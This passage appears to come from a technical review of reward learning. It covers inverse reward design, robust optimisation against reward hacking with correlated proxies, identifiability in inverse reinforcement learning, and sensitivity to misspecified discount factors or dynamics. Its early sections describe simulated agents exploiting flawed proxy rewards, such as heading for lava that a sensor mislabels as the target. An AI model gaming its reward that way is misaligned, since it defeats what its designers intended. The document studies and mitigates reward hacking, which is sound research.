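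In the side-effect condition, each terrain had its own feature, including lava, which appeared only on the test maps, as in the worked example.

The reward-hacking condition tested whether a robot would exploit a flaw in its reward. Two sensors each reported whether a cell was dirt, grass or target, and in training they always agreed. On the test maps, one sensor reported lava as grass and the other reported it as target. A robot that literally optimised a proxy based on the second sensor would head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. IRD treats a reward based on the first sensor as equally likely, because both rewards produce the same behaviour in training. Lava counts as a target under only one of these rewards, while the real target counts as one under both, so the worst-case planner goes to the real target.

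The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions. The paper shows the results in a bar chart whose scale runs to 40%, but doesn't give the rates in the text.

These two conditions give the robot an unrealistic advantage, since a designer who never thought of lava is unlikely to have built a lava detector. In the other two conditions, the robot saw only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten about lava. In the raw-observation version, a linear regression on 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains turned the 50 numbers into a reward, which gave lava an arbitrary value. The IRD robot still avoided lava, because many weight vectors that fit the training behaviour happened to penalise lava's pattern of numbers, and the robot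 planned for the worst of them.

In the classifier version, a program labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy reward was based on those labels. All the robots did worse, the literal one because a single lava cell labelled "target" was enough to attract it. If each lava cell had a 10% chance of that label, for example, a map with ten lava cells would contain at least one false target 65% of the time.

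Another reason IRD did worse is that its candidate rewards were linear in the 50 raw numbers, but the training behaviour came from a robot that planned on labels, which are a non-linear function of those numbers. IRD had to find a linear reward that reproduced this behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward was. Finding such a reward is much easier when the proxy is itself linear in the raw numbers.

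The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that IRD with a worst-case planner keeps a simulated robot out of terrain that was missing from training. The measure doesn't show how often the robots reached the target or how long their detours were, and a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The preliminary comparison used to choose the planning rule also included the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, so those conditions are not fully independent tests of the rule.

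The conference reviewers of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liked the idea more than the evidence. One called the formulation "quite elegant" and recommended acceptance, but described the test problems as toys and wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward that came from a human. IRD is a theory of how people write reward functions, but no person wrote a proxy reward in any of the experiments. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions and set the target rewards themselves in the other two.

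### What caution costs

A worst-case planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Suppose a strange yellow cell replaces the lava on the short route, and the robot believes there is a 98% chance that the cell is worth +20 and a 2% chance that it is worth −10. The cell is worth 19.4 on average, but if the robot considers both possible values, it will plan for the worse one and take the long route.

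In practice, the robot considers only the candidates in its sample. A sample of 50 weight vectors includes the 2% candidate about 64% of the time, and a sample of 200 includes it about 98% of the time. The sample size therefore partly determines how cautious the robot is.

The prior matters even more, because it alone determines what the robot believes about lava. If the prior had allowed lava weights no lower than −5, the short route's worst case would have been −6 and the cautious robot would have crossed the lava. IRD can identify which parts of the proxy not to trust, but someone still has to decide how bad the alternatives might be. One reviewer asked what to do about the prior and supposed there would be no universal answer.

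Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to overcome its excessive caution by asking the designer follow-up questions. In the example, a robot that learned the lava weight before setting out would have an even chance of taking the short route at −1 or the long one at −7. Its expected reward would be −4, compared with −6 at best without asking. Tracking uncertainty is therefore useful even to a robot that maximises expected reward, and Hadfield-Menell shows more generally that uncertainty about what a person values creates an incentive to seek supervision. Liampas simulates a robot that plans cautiously but also collects environments it meets in use and asks about them in batches, so that it can learn about new features.

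Computation is another obstacle. Inverse reward design has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers, which is feasible on a small grid but a bottleneck in larger environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested using approximate planners to scale it up.

Another weakness is that the method assumes the designer's errors are random. Suppose she consistently overestimates the damage the robot does to grass, and writes proxies for three environments like the one in the example. The robot's odds that grass is worse than dirt rise from about 7 to 1 after the first proxy to about 400 to 1 after the third, even though she has only repeated the same mistake. Worst-case planning then offers little protection, because the posterior almost rules out the correct reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study systematic errors and to run experiments with people.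 They also acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work if no candidate reward is close to the true one, for example because the features can't express it.

### Planning against every correlated reward

Recent methods keep the idea of planning under an uncertain reward but don't model the designer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards where several value estimates disagree or where annotators disagree. This reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% on gridworld benchmarks with simulated annotators. The method assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong where disagreement is greater. If all the annotators overlook the same problem, that produces no disagreement, so the method would miss it.

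*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also uses a worst-case approach. Its method starts with a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is some existing way of behaving. It assumes that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, and the method looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. If the reference policy never enters lava, the correlation places no limit on how bad lava could be, so the method would treat it as dangerous for much the same reason as IRD does.

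Rewards in this set all have the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which can be fixed at 0 and 1. This provides a built-in reference point, since the reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set. After the proxy is rescaled in the same way, the worst case for a policy π that stays where the reference policy goes has an exact formula:

r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

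E[proxy] is the average proxy reward under π, and χ² measures how far π departs from the reference policy in the states and actions it visits. A policy's worst case improves as its average proxy reward rises and worsens as it departs further from the reference policy. A lower r increases the penalty for departing. Suppose a policy has an average proxy reward of 2 and χ² = 13. With r = 0.9, its worst case is about +0.5, which guarantees an improvement over the reference policy if the true reward is in the set. With r = 0.4, its worst case is about −1.9, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

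The formula corresponds to the whole-trajectory rule in Lavaland, because one reward function has to apply everywhere. Liu and colleagues note that this can make the planner less conservative than one that assumes the worst separately in each state. They also solve for the worst reward directly, which avoids the sampling problem that favoured the per-step rule in Lavaland.

They compared their max-min method with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method that optimises one fixed proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy. The five test environments were traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering gridworld and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a small language model supplied the proxy and a larger one the true reward. In the pandemic environment, the proxy left out political costs. The true rewards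 below are in each environment's own units, and the worst-case rewards are on a scale where the reference policy scores 0.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
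| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

In all five environments, the max-min policies did better than ORPO in the worst case, often by a huge margin, and earned more true reward than the reference policy. ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic environment, an outcome both methods are meant to prevent. But ORPO earned more true reward than max-min in three of the five environments.

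The max-min policies all have negative worst-case scores, so none is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. Copying the reference policy would have scored 0, which means the trained policies fell short of the best score possible under their own objective. Their gains in true reward came from scoring much higher under the actual reward than under the worst one in the set.

Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. When those features were the ones in the proxy, the trained policies had positive worst cases, +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. When they were the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore failed when the designer had left features out of the proxy, which is the situation IRD was meant to handle.

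Someone also has to choose r, and the results are very sensitive to it. In the tomato environment, the max-min policy earned a true reward of 8.24 with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.37 with r = 0.9, both far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of states and actions for which the true reward is known. Estimating r requires someone who can score at least some behaviour correctly, and it measures the correlation only over states and actions that the reference policy already reaches.

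## How much of the reward can perfect observation determine?

In the grass example, the designer's proxy gave the robot no information about lava because lava made no difference to what the robot did in training. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem even when everything is familiar. Suppose an observer watches the courier until she has taken every possible step from every square many times, and also knows the map, her discount factor and exactly how she turns values into choices. Many reward functions will still fit her behaviour equally well. This is called partial identifiability, and the reward functions that fit make up the feasible reward set. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this ambiguity remains even with more data and also affects rewards learned from comparisons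 between trajectories.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a count explains why even perfect observation of a policy can't fully determine the reward. A town with 30 squares and four possible steps from each has 120 rewards to find, one for each step from each square. The probabilities of the four steps must add up to 1, so the courier's policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, or 90 in total. That leaves 30 numbers free, one for each square.

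Cao and colleagues prove that the free numbers are the values of the squares. Suppose the courier follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, with entropy weight α, and takes every step with some positive probability. The observer can then pick any value v(s) for each square, and exactly one reward function produces both those values and her policy:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. If the observer sets every v to 0, the reward is just α times the logarithm of the courier's own action probabilities, so it rewards her for doing what she usually does. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly but contains no information about mud beyond what her policy already contains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that running a standard form of IRL over rewards of this kind is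 equivalent to fitting the policy directly, so without some restriction on the reward, IRL can amount to imitation.

### Reward changes that leave behaviour the same

Potential shaping accounts for the free values. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and changes the reward of each transition to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 10 at a café and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 9 to any step into the café and subtracts 10 from any step out of it. If the courier leaves one step after she arrives, discounting reduces the penalty for leaving to 9, and the two changes cancel. If she stays longer, shaping subtracts 1 for each step she spends inside, and the discounted total is still zero. An observer therefore can't tell whether she loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about it. On any path, all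 the shaping terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which she can't influence.

Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case, in which all states have the same potential. It leaves behaviour unchanged if the rewards continue forever or for a fixed time, but can change it if the agent decides when the rewards stop. If the courier's walk ends at the office and each square is worth 1 more, the road has a return of 0 and the park has a return of −2w. She then takes the road whenever she minds mud at all, whereas before she took it only if w was above 1.

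Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. It does change how consistently a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses the better options, because it changes the gaps between their values. An observer can therefore work out the scale of the reward from the agent's behaviour, but only if they know β, since doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the choice probabilities the same.

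Redistribution over next states applies when an action's result is uncertain and the reward depends on that result. It raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another, keeping the average the same. It can also change the reward arbitrarily for transitions that never happen.

### Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational agent whose β is known, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true for a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose α is known. Neither change affects the ranking of policies by expected return, so the behaviour of either agent determines that ranking for all policies, including those the agent would hardly ever follow.

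Optimal behaviour generally reveals only which policies are best. Suppose the courier can also take a canal path. If she is optimal and always takes the road, nobody can tell whether she prefers the park or the canal. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she sometimes takes the worse routes, and how often she takes each one depends on how bad she considers it. With β = 1, if she takes the road 80% of the time, the park 15% and the canal 5%, then the road's reward is higher than the park's by log(80/15) ≈ 1.67, and the park's is higher than the canal's by log(15/5) ≈ 1.10.

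| Change to the reward | Optimal behaviour | Boltzmann or causal-entropy behaviour (β or α known) | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive scaling | Same | Usually different | Same |
| Lower reward for an action that is never best | Same | Different | Usually different |

An observer can be certain of even the set of best policies only if an optimal agent uses every action that ties for best. If the canal is exactly as good as the road but the courier always takes the road out of habit, the observer can't discover the tie.

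For the two noisy models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this for maximum causal entropy by showing that every reward in the feasible set gives the same difference in value between any two policies. So even the reward for doing what the courier usually does will correctly identify her best route in her own town.

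### Why the answer may not carry over to new dynamics

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B, each with probability one half, and the alternative is a safe option worth 2 under either of two reward functions. One reward function gives 1 for either state, and the other gives 11 for A and −9 for B. Both make the action worth 1 on average, so the safe option is better under both, and no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them.

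Now suppose that the probability of reaching A rises to 0.6.

| Reward for (A, B) | Value at 0.5 and 0.5 | Value at 0.6 and 0.4 | Best choice after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Safe option |
| (11, −9) | 1 | 3 | Risky action |

An observer who picked the wrong reward function would now give bad advice. A smaller change in the probabilities can cause the same problem, because the feasible set also contains more extreme rewards. With 1,001 for A and −999 for B, the risky action is still worth 1 at even odds, but worth 3 if the probability of A rises to 0.501.

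Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards that come arbitrarily close to ranking the policies in opposite orders in the new environment. They prove a similar result for planning with a new discount factor.

These theorems concern the worst pair of rewards, and they allow rewards of any size. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the change from 0.5 to 0.501 alters the value of the risky action by less than 0.02. So the theorems show that behaviour alone can't guarantee transfer, but not that transfer usually fails when the observer knows something else about the reward.

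One restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state and the action, as Cao and colleagues do. This leaves nothing to redistribute, but potential shaping can still mislead the observer when the transition probabilities change. Suppose a step leads to the café half the time. Shaping adds 9 for arriving, so the average bonus for the step is 4.5. If the reward can't depend on the next state, the observer has to record this average as part of the reward for the step. In a town where the same step reaches the café 90% of the time, the bonus is still 4.5, but the expected discounted penalty for leaving the café rises from 4.5 to 8.1. The step now looks 3.6 worse than it is.

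The reward function that rewards doing what the courier usually does fails for the same reason. In a new town, it still rewards the step she used to take from each square, wherever that step now leads.

### Observing more than one environment

Cao and colleagues show that a second environment can remove the ambiguity. In the café example, let a be the reward for entering and b the reward for leaving one step later. Going through the café is then worth a + γb more than walking past. If the courier has γ = 0.9 and is indifferent, the observer learns only that a + 0.9b = 0, which fits both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (9, −10). A second courier with the same rewards but less patience, with γ = 0.5, would value the café at 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. Observing both couriers therefore gives two equations, which together determine a and b.

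In general, the observer writes down the formula for the feasible rewards twice, once for each environment, and requires the two results to match. In the town with 30 squares, this gives 120 equations for 60 unknown values. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails: one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way. (Constant potentials always do this, which is why the constant remains unknown.)

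Closing a single road, for example, wouldn't be enough. Suppose a step that used to lead to the bridge now leads to the market, and everything else stays the same. Any potential that is equal at the bridge and the market has the same effect in both environments, so the observer still can't rule it out.

The theorem also assumes that the reward for each state and action is the same in both environments. This isn't true of the risky action if its reward is (11, −9), because its average reward rises from 1 to 3. An observer who allows for this can recover the two rewards by solving 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 3. But for an action with ten possible next states, the observer would need at least ten different sets of probabilities.

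Small differences between environments are also much less useful with real data. If the second environment has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an error of 0.01 in the estimated value of the risky action changes the inferred gap between x and y by 0.1. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the same error changes the gap by 10. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the answer.

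The hardest condition to check is that the reward is the same. Two couriers who differ in patience may also differ in how much they mind mud. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has to assume that its experts share a reward while differing in dynamics or discount factors. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if an experimenter can instead choose new environments for the same agent, a few may be enough.

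A deadline can partly substitute for a second environment. On her last step before the deadline, the courier's choice depends only on immediate rewards and a final reward, which the observer is assumed to know. Her earlier choices depend on immediate and future rewards in different proportions. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change over time, these differences can be enough to identify it up to a constant.

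It isn't enough on an ordinary grid where the courier has to move at every step. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes her from one colour to the other, so adding c to the reward on every black square and subtracting c/γ on every white one doesn't change her choices. If she can stand still on her starting square, she no longer has to alternate colours. A deadline one step longer than it takes to reach the farthest square is then enough, provided that the outcome of each step is certain.

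### Anchors and simple rewards

Econometricians often have data from only one environment, so they instead assume they know the reward of one action in each state, such as doing nothing, and usually set it to zero. This anchor action supplies the one number missing for each state. Kang traces the classical result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

In the café example, the observer might anchor the rewards by assuming that leaving is worth 0. Since a + 0.9b = 0, entering must then be worth 0 as well. If the true rewards are 9 and −10, this answer is wrong, and nothing the courier does in that town can reveal the mistake. The anchor makes the answer unique, but a different anchor would have fitted her behaviour just as well, so the observer needs a separate reason to believe the one they chose.

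Sometimes data can justify the assumption used to pin down the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the single anchor action with an average over actions. For example, suppose hospital records show the average outcome for each type of patient under standard care. The method can require the average reward under standard care to match those outcomes, and then find how much better or worse each treatment is. To do this, it estimates the doctors' policy and then solves a linear equation for the missing values. Because the assumption is based on measured outcomes, it is easier to defend than a convention that doing nothing is worth zero.

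Other methods restrict the form of the reward. The crawling ant in Fu's experiment trained on a reward from one of them, adversarial IRL. This method is guaranteed to recover the true reward only under strong conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The ant's success therefore doesn't show that inferred rewards transfer in general.

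Another option is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because there is a free value for every state at every time step. They look for the reward function that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the observed period, keeping the reward constant for as long as a constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new interval. They prove that it always finds the smallest number of changes and that its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

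They also look for rewards that need as few features as possible, which is harder and requires an approximation. Their examples are gridworlds. Whether either preference suits real people depends on the person. Someone who changes jobs may have a few sudden changes in what she values, while the values of someone who slowly tires of walking change gradually. The fewest-changes rule can also leave several constant rewards that fit the same interval, and the algorithm then picks one.

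### Acting without knowing which reward is right

The feasible set contains every reward consistent with all the evidence, such as demonstrations and comparisons between two trajectories. Most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose to keep the whole set and consider what the reward will be used for. The planner then picks the option whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest.

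For planning in a new environment, the loss is regret, meaning how far the chosen option's expected reward falls short of the best available. Suppose the earlier risky action yields its two rewards with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the observer knows that these rewards average 1 and differ by at most 20. The action's expected reward could then be anything from −1 to 3, while the safe option is worth 2. Choosing the risky action could therefore lead to a regret of up to 3, and choosing the safe option to a regret of up to 1. If the planner can randomise, it minimises its worst-case expected regret by taking the risky action a quarter of the time, which limits that regret to 0.75 at either extreme.

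Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. The observer can use it to decide whether the ambiguity matters. An observer who can accept a loss of 0.75 doesn't need to identify the reward, but otherwise needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee. The same evidence can have zero uninformativeness for planning in the original environment but high uninformativeness for planning in a different one.

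Regret also avoids the reference-point problem from Lavaland, because adding a constant to the value of every option under one reward function doesn't change the regret. But the method still needs bounds on the reward. If the two rewards of the risky action could differ by any amount, its value at the new probabilities could be arbitrarily high or low, and the planner's worst-case regret would be unbounded.

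When the task is to report a reward function rather than choose a policy, Lazzati and Metelli would report the one whose greatest distance from any feasible reward is smallest. This reward may not be feasible itself, meaning that it may not explain the behaviour, just as the point that minimises the greatest distance to the villages around a bay may be in the water. Their algorithm covers the narrower task of estimating how strongly an agent prefers one policy to another, and they illustrate it with a proof-of-concept experiment.

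### When several agents interact

With several agents, each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Observers usually assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates the resulting ambiguity with the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt stag, the observer learns that neither would gain by switching to hare, but nothing about what happens when the other hunter switches.

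The table gives each hunter's payoff in an ordinary stag hunt and in the two alternatives that Freihaut and Ramponi use. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium in all three.

| Game | Both hunt stag | I hunt stag, partner hunts hare | I hunt hare, partner hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| First alternative | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second alternative | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 |

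In the ordinary game, hunting hare together is also an equilibrium. In the first alternative it isn't, because hunting stag is better whatever the partner does. In the second, hunting different animals is an equilibrium. An observer who chose the wrong payoffs could therefore predict behaviour that would never occur in the real game.

Even the correct payoffs don't determine what the hunters will do, because the ordinary game has two equilibria, one worth more than the other. This problem doesn't arise in single-agent IRL, where all optimal policies have the same value. Freihaut and Ramponi propose making the equilibrium unique by adding an entropy bonus to each player's payoff, but the bonus has to be large enough. In the ordinary game, an entropy weight of 0.1 still leaves one equilibrium where both hunters almost always hunt stag and another where they almost always hunt hare. With a weight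 of 1 or more, only one equilibrium remains.

Noise helps to identify payoffs in games, as it does with one agent. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies two-player games in which each player responds noisily to the other and the payoffs are weighted sums of known features. It shows that the observed play determines the weights if and only if it provides enough independent equations. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) drops the assumption that the observer knows how noisy the players are. It then has to fix the scale of the payoffs by convention, because larger payoffs with noisier players can produce the same behaviour as smaller payoffs with less noisy players. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) avoids such assumptions and estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play.

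Changing the environment reveals less about payoffs when there are several agents than when there is one. Suppose a firm earns 10 in a market if its rival stays out and 0 if the rival enters. If the rival enters half the time, the firm's average payoff is 5, the same as if it earned 5 whatever the rival did. Liu and Lin (2026) prove in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that no number of changes to the transition function can make up for seeing too few different rival policies. If payoffs can take any form, the observer needs two transition functions and at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) rival policies, rounded up, where M is the number of market states and B is the number of actions open to the rivals. With two states and two rival actions, that is three policies.

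The three policies also have to differ enough to be useful. A rival that enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502 meets the requirement, but we could learn almost nothing about the payoffs from the data. Liu and Lin find a similar problem in data on American and Southwest Airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4% of cases, so there was little evidence about how American behaves without it. Even the best-measured effect of the rival on payoffs had a range of plausible values almost six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to match would take about 35 times as much information.

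## What happens when the discount factor, rationality or dynamics are set wrongly?

An observer can infer how the courier ranks every policy from her noisy behaviour, but only if the observer knows her rationality parameter, her discount factor and the transition function of her town. In practice the observer has to choose a value for each. Skalse and Abate say that researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which one an agent used.

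With enough data, an observer can get the rationality parameter badly wrong and still rank the courier's options correctly. But an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can reverse the ranking for some reward functions.

### The rationality parameter sets the scale

A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. An observer who assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large, which rank all policies in the same order. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β in this sense, and that the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates any error in α. If the ranking has to be exactly right, these are the only errors that the two models tolerate.

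The proof assumes unlimited data and applies to the ranking in the environment where the agent acted. The correct ranking carries over to another town only if the observer can also rescale the whole reward. In the courier's case, the observer has fixed the penalty per step at 1 and can adjust only the mud penalty w. Suppose the courier takes the road on 80% of a very large number of mornings, and her true β is 1. The table shows the w that an observer would infer under three assumptions about β, and the route each value implies in the town where the dry route takes eight squares instead of six.

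| Assumed β | Inferred w | Cost of park in the second town | Cost of road | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 8.8 | 8 | Road |
| 1 (true) | 1.69 | 7.4 | 8 | Park |
| 2 | 1.35 | 6.7 | 8 | Park |

All three values of w are above 1, so each observer ranks the two routes correctly in the original town. In the second town, the observer who assumes β = 0.5 sends her along the road, which is about 0.6 worse for her than the park.

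Mixing several kinds of feedback can distort the inferred rewards even in one town with unlimited data. Suppose the courier minds a muddy square and a steep square equally, with a penalty of 1 for each. The observer learns about mud from her walks, where her β is 1, and about steepness from her answers to a questionnaire, where her β is 4 because she has time to think. If he assumes β = 1 for both, he infers a penalty of 1 for mud and 4 for steepness. Rescaling both penalties by the same factor can't correct this, because their ratio is wrong.

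With little data, β also determines how much the observer trusts each choice. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the courier minds mud (w = 2) but is so careless that her β is 0.1. She takes the road only 55% of the time, and has a 41% chance of taking the park more often than the road in her first five mornings. Suppose she takes the park on three of those mornings, and the observer initially considered w = 0 and w = 2 equally likely. An observer who knows her β still believes there is a 45% chance that she minds mud, while one who assumes β = 5 puts the chance at about 0.005%.

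Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. The observer learns more slowly, but if the courier never makes mistakes, her true reward stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β he assumes.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around grids of coloured cells. A robot received five pieces of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or emergency stops) and then planned with the average of its posterior. When the feedback was very noisy, a robot that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret than one that first fitted β to the person, and the fitted value worked about as well as the true one. The researchers also simulated people whose β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A robot that chose its own questions needed the right values both to decide what kind of feedback to ask for and to interpret the answers.

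Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which participants gave through deliberately slippery controls, but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. To fit β, the researchers had to tell people which reward function to pursue and watch how well they pursued it. They concede that this may be difficult in other settings.

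### How far apart are two reward functions?

To measure how wrong an inferred reward function is, we need a distance between reward functions. Comparing their values directly doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't tell us whether they rank policies the same way. Doubling a reward function can change its values a lot, but the ranking of policies stays the same. If the values are all close to zero, negating them barely changes them but reverses the ranking.

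Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the STARC distance, short for standardised reward comparison. It takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. "Size" here means the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
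2. Divide each result by its own size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate chose it because a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret when an agent optimises one reward function instead of the other.

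Suppose the courier makes a single choice between the road, the park and the canal, which are worth 2, 1 and 0. The first two steps subtract the average and divide by the size, which gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). If the park and the canal swap values, the result is (0.71, −0.71, 0). The straight-line distance between these is 1, so the STARC distance is 0.5. Both reward functions rank the road first, but they rank the park and the canal in opposite orders.

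A distance of 0.5 also separates every reward function that prefers some policies to others from one under which all policies are equally good. An observer who ignores the data and reports that the courier doesn't care where she walks is therefore never off by more than 0.5. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions, but by their formula orthogonal ones are about 0.71 apart.)

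In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer with the wrong discount factor or dynamics can't be sure of getting the ranking exactly right. They presumed that a small error would still give a similar ranking, but the 2024 theorems rule out any guarantee of this. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, nobody can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, so in the worst case inference does no better than ignoring the data. The same is true if the transition function is wrong, even for only one action in one state.

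The theorem about discount factors covers every behaviour model that potential shaping doesn't affect, including the three standard ones. It holds in every environment except those where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for people who discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays.

### A discount factor of 0.95 or 0.96

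For example, an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or enter a waiting state and collect 2 when it leaves one step later. Its discount factor is 0.95, so waiting is worth 1.90 and the agent prefers to wait.

Potential shaping with a potential of 1,000 on the waiting state adds 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 to the reward for entering the state and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it.

| Reward function | Reward for entering | Reward for leaving | Value of waiting at 0.95 | Value of waiting at 0.96 |
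|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Shaped | 950 | −998 | 1.90 | −8.08 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves identically under both reward functions, so an observer who believes the discount factor is 0.96 sees the same data in both cases and has no basis for giving different answers. But at 0.96 the agent should wait under the original reward and take the 1 under the shaped one, so no learner can be right about both.

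The two reward functions agree at the agent's own discount factor, but the observer could still choose one that fails there, because its search accepts any reward function that explains the behaviour at 0.96. One such function gives a reward of −960 for entering the waiting state and 1,001.98 for leaving it. This makes waiting worth 1.90 at 0.96, as required, but −8.12 at 0.95.

A smaller error can still reverse the choice if the potential is large enough. An error of 0.01 reverses it when the potential is above 92, and an error of 0.001 reverses it when the potential is above about 900.

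### How much does the worst case matter?

The shaped reward is strange to attribute to anyone, because the agent gains 950 and then loses 998 when the choice is only between a reward of 1 now and 2 later. Like the results about transfer to new dynamics, the 2024 theorems concern only the worst pair of reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could remove such pairs, but the restricted set would still have to contain the true reward.

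In the waiting example, a loose restriction on rewards is enough to keep a small error in the discount factor from reversing the choice. If the observer knows that taking the money now is worth 1 and that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, then every reward function that makes waiting worth 1.90 at a discount factor of 0.95 makes it worth at least 1.81 at 0.96. None of these functions would reverse the choice unless the discount factor fell below 0.86.

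An anchor, meaning a reward the observer already knows, works even better. If the observer knows that entering the waiting state gives zero reward, the reward for leaving must be 2. An observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.96 infers 1.98, an error of 1%.

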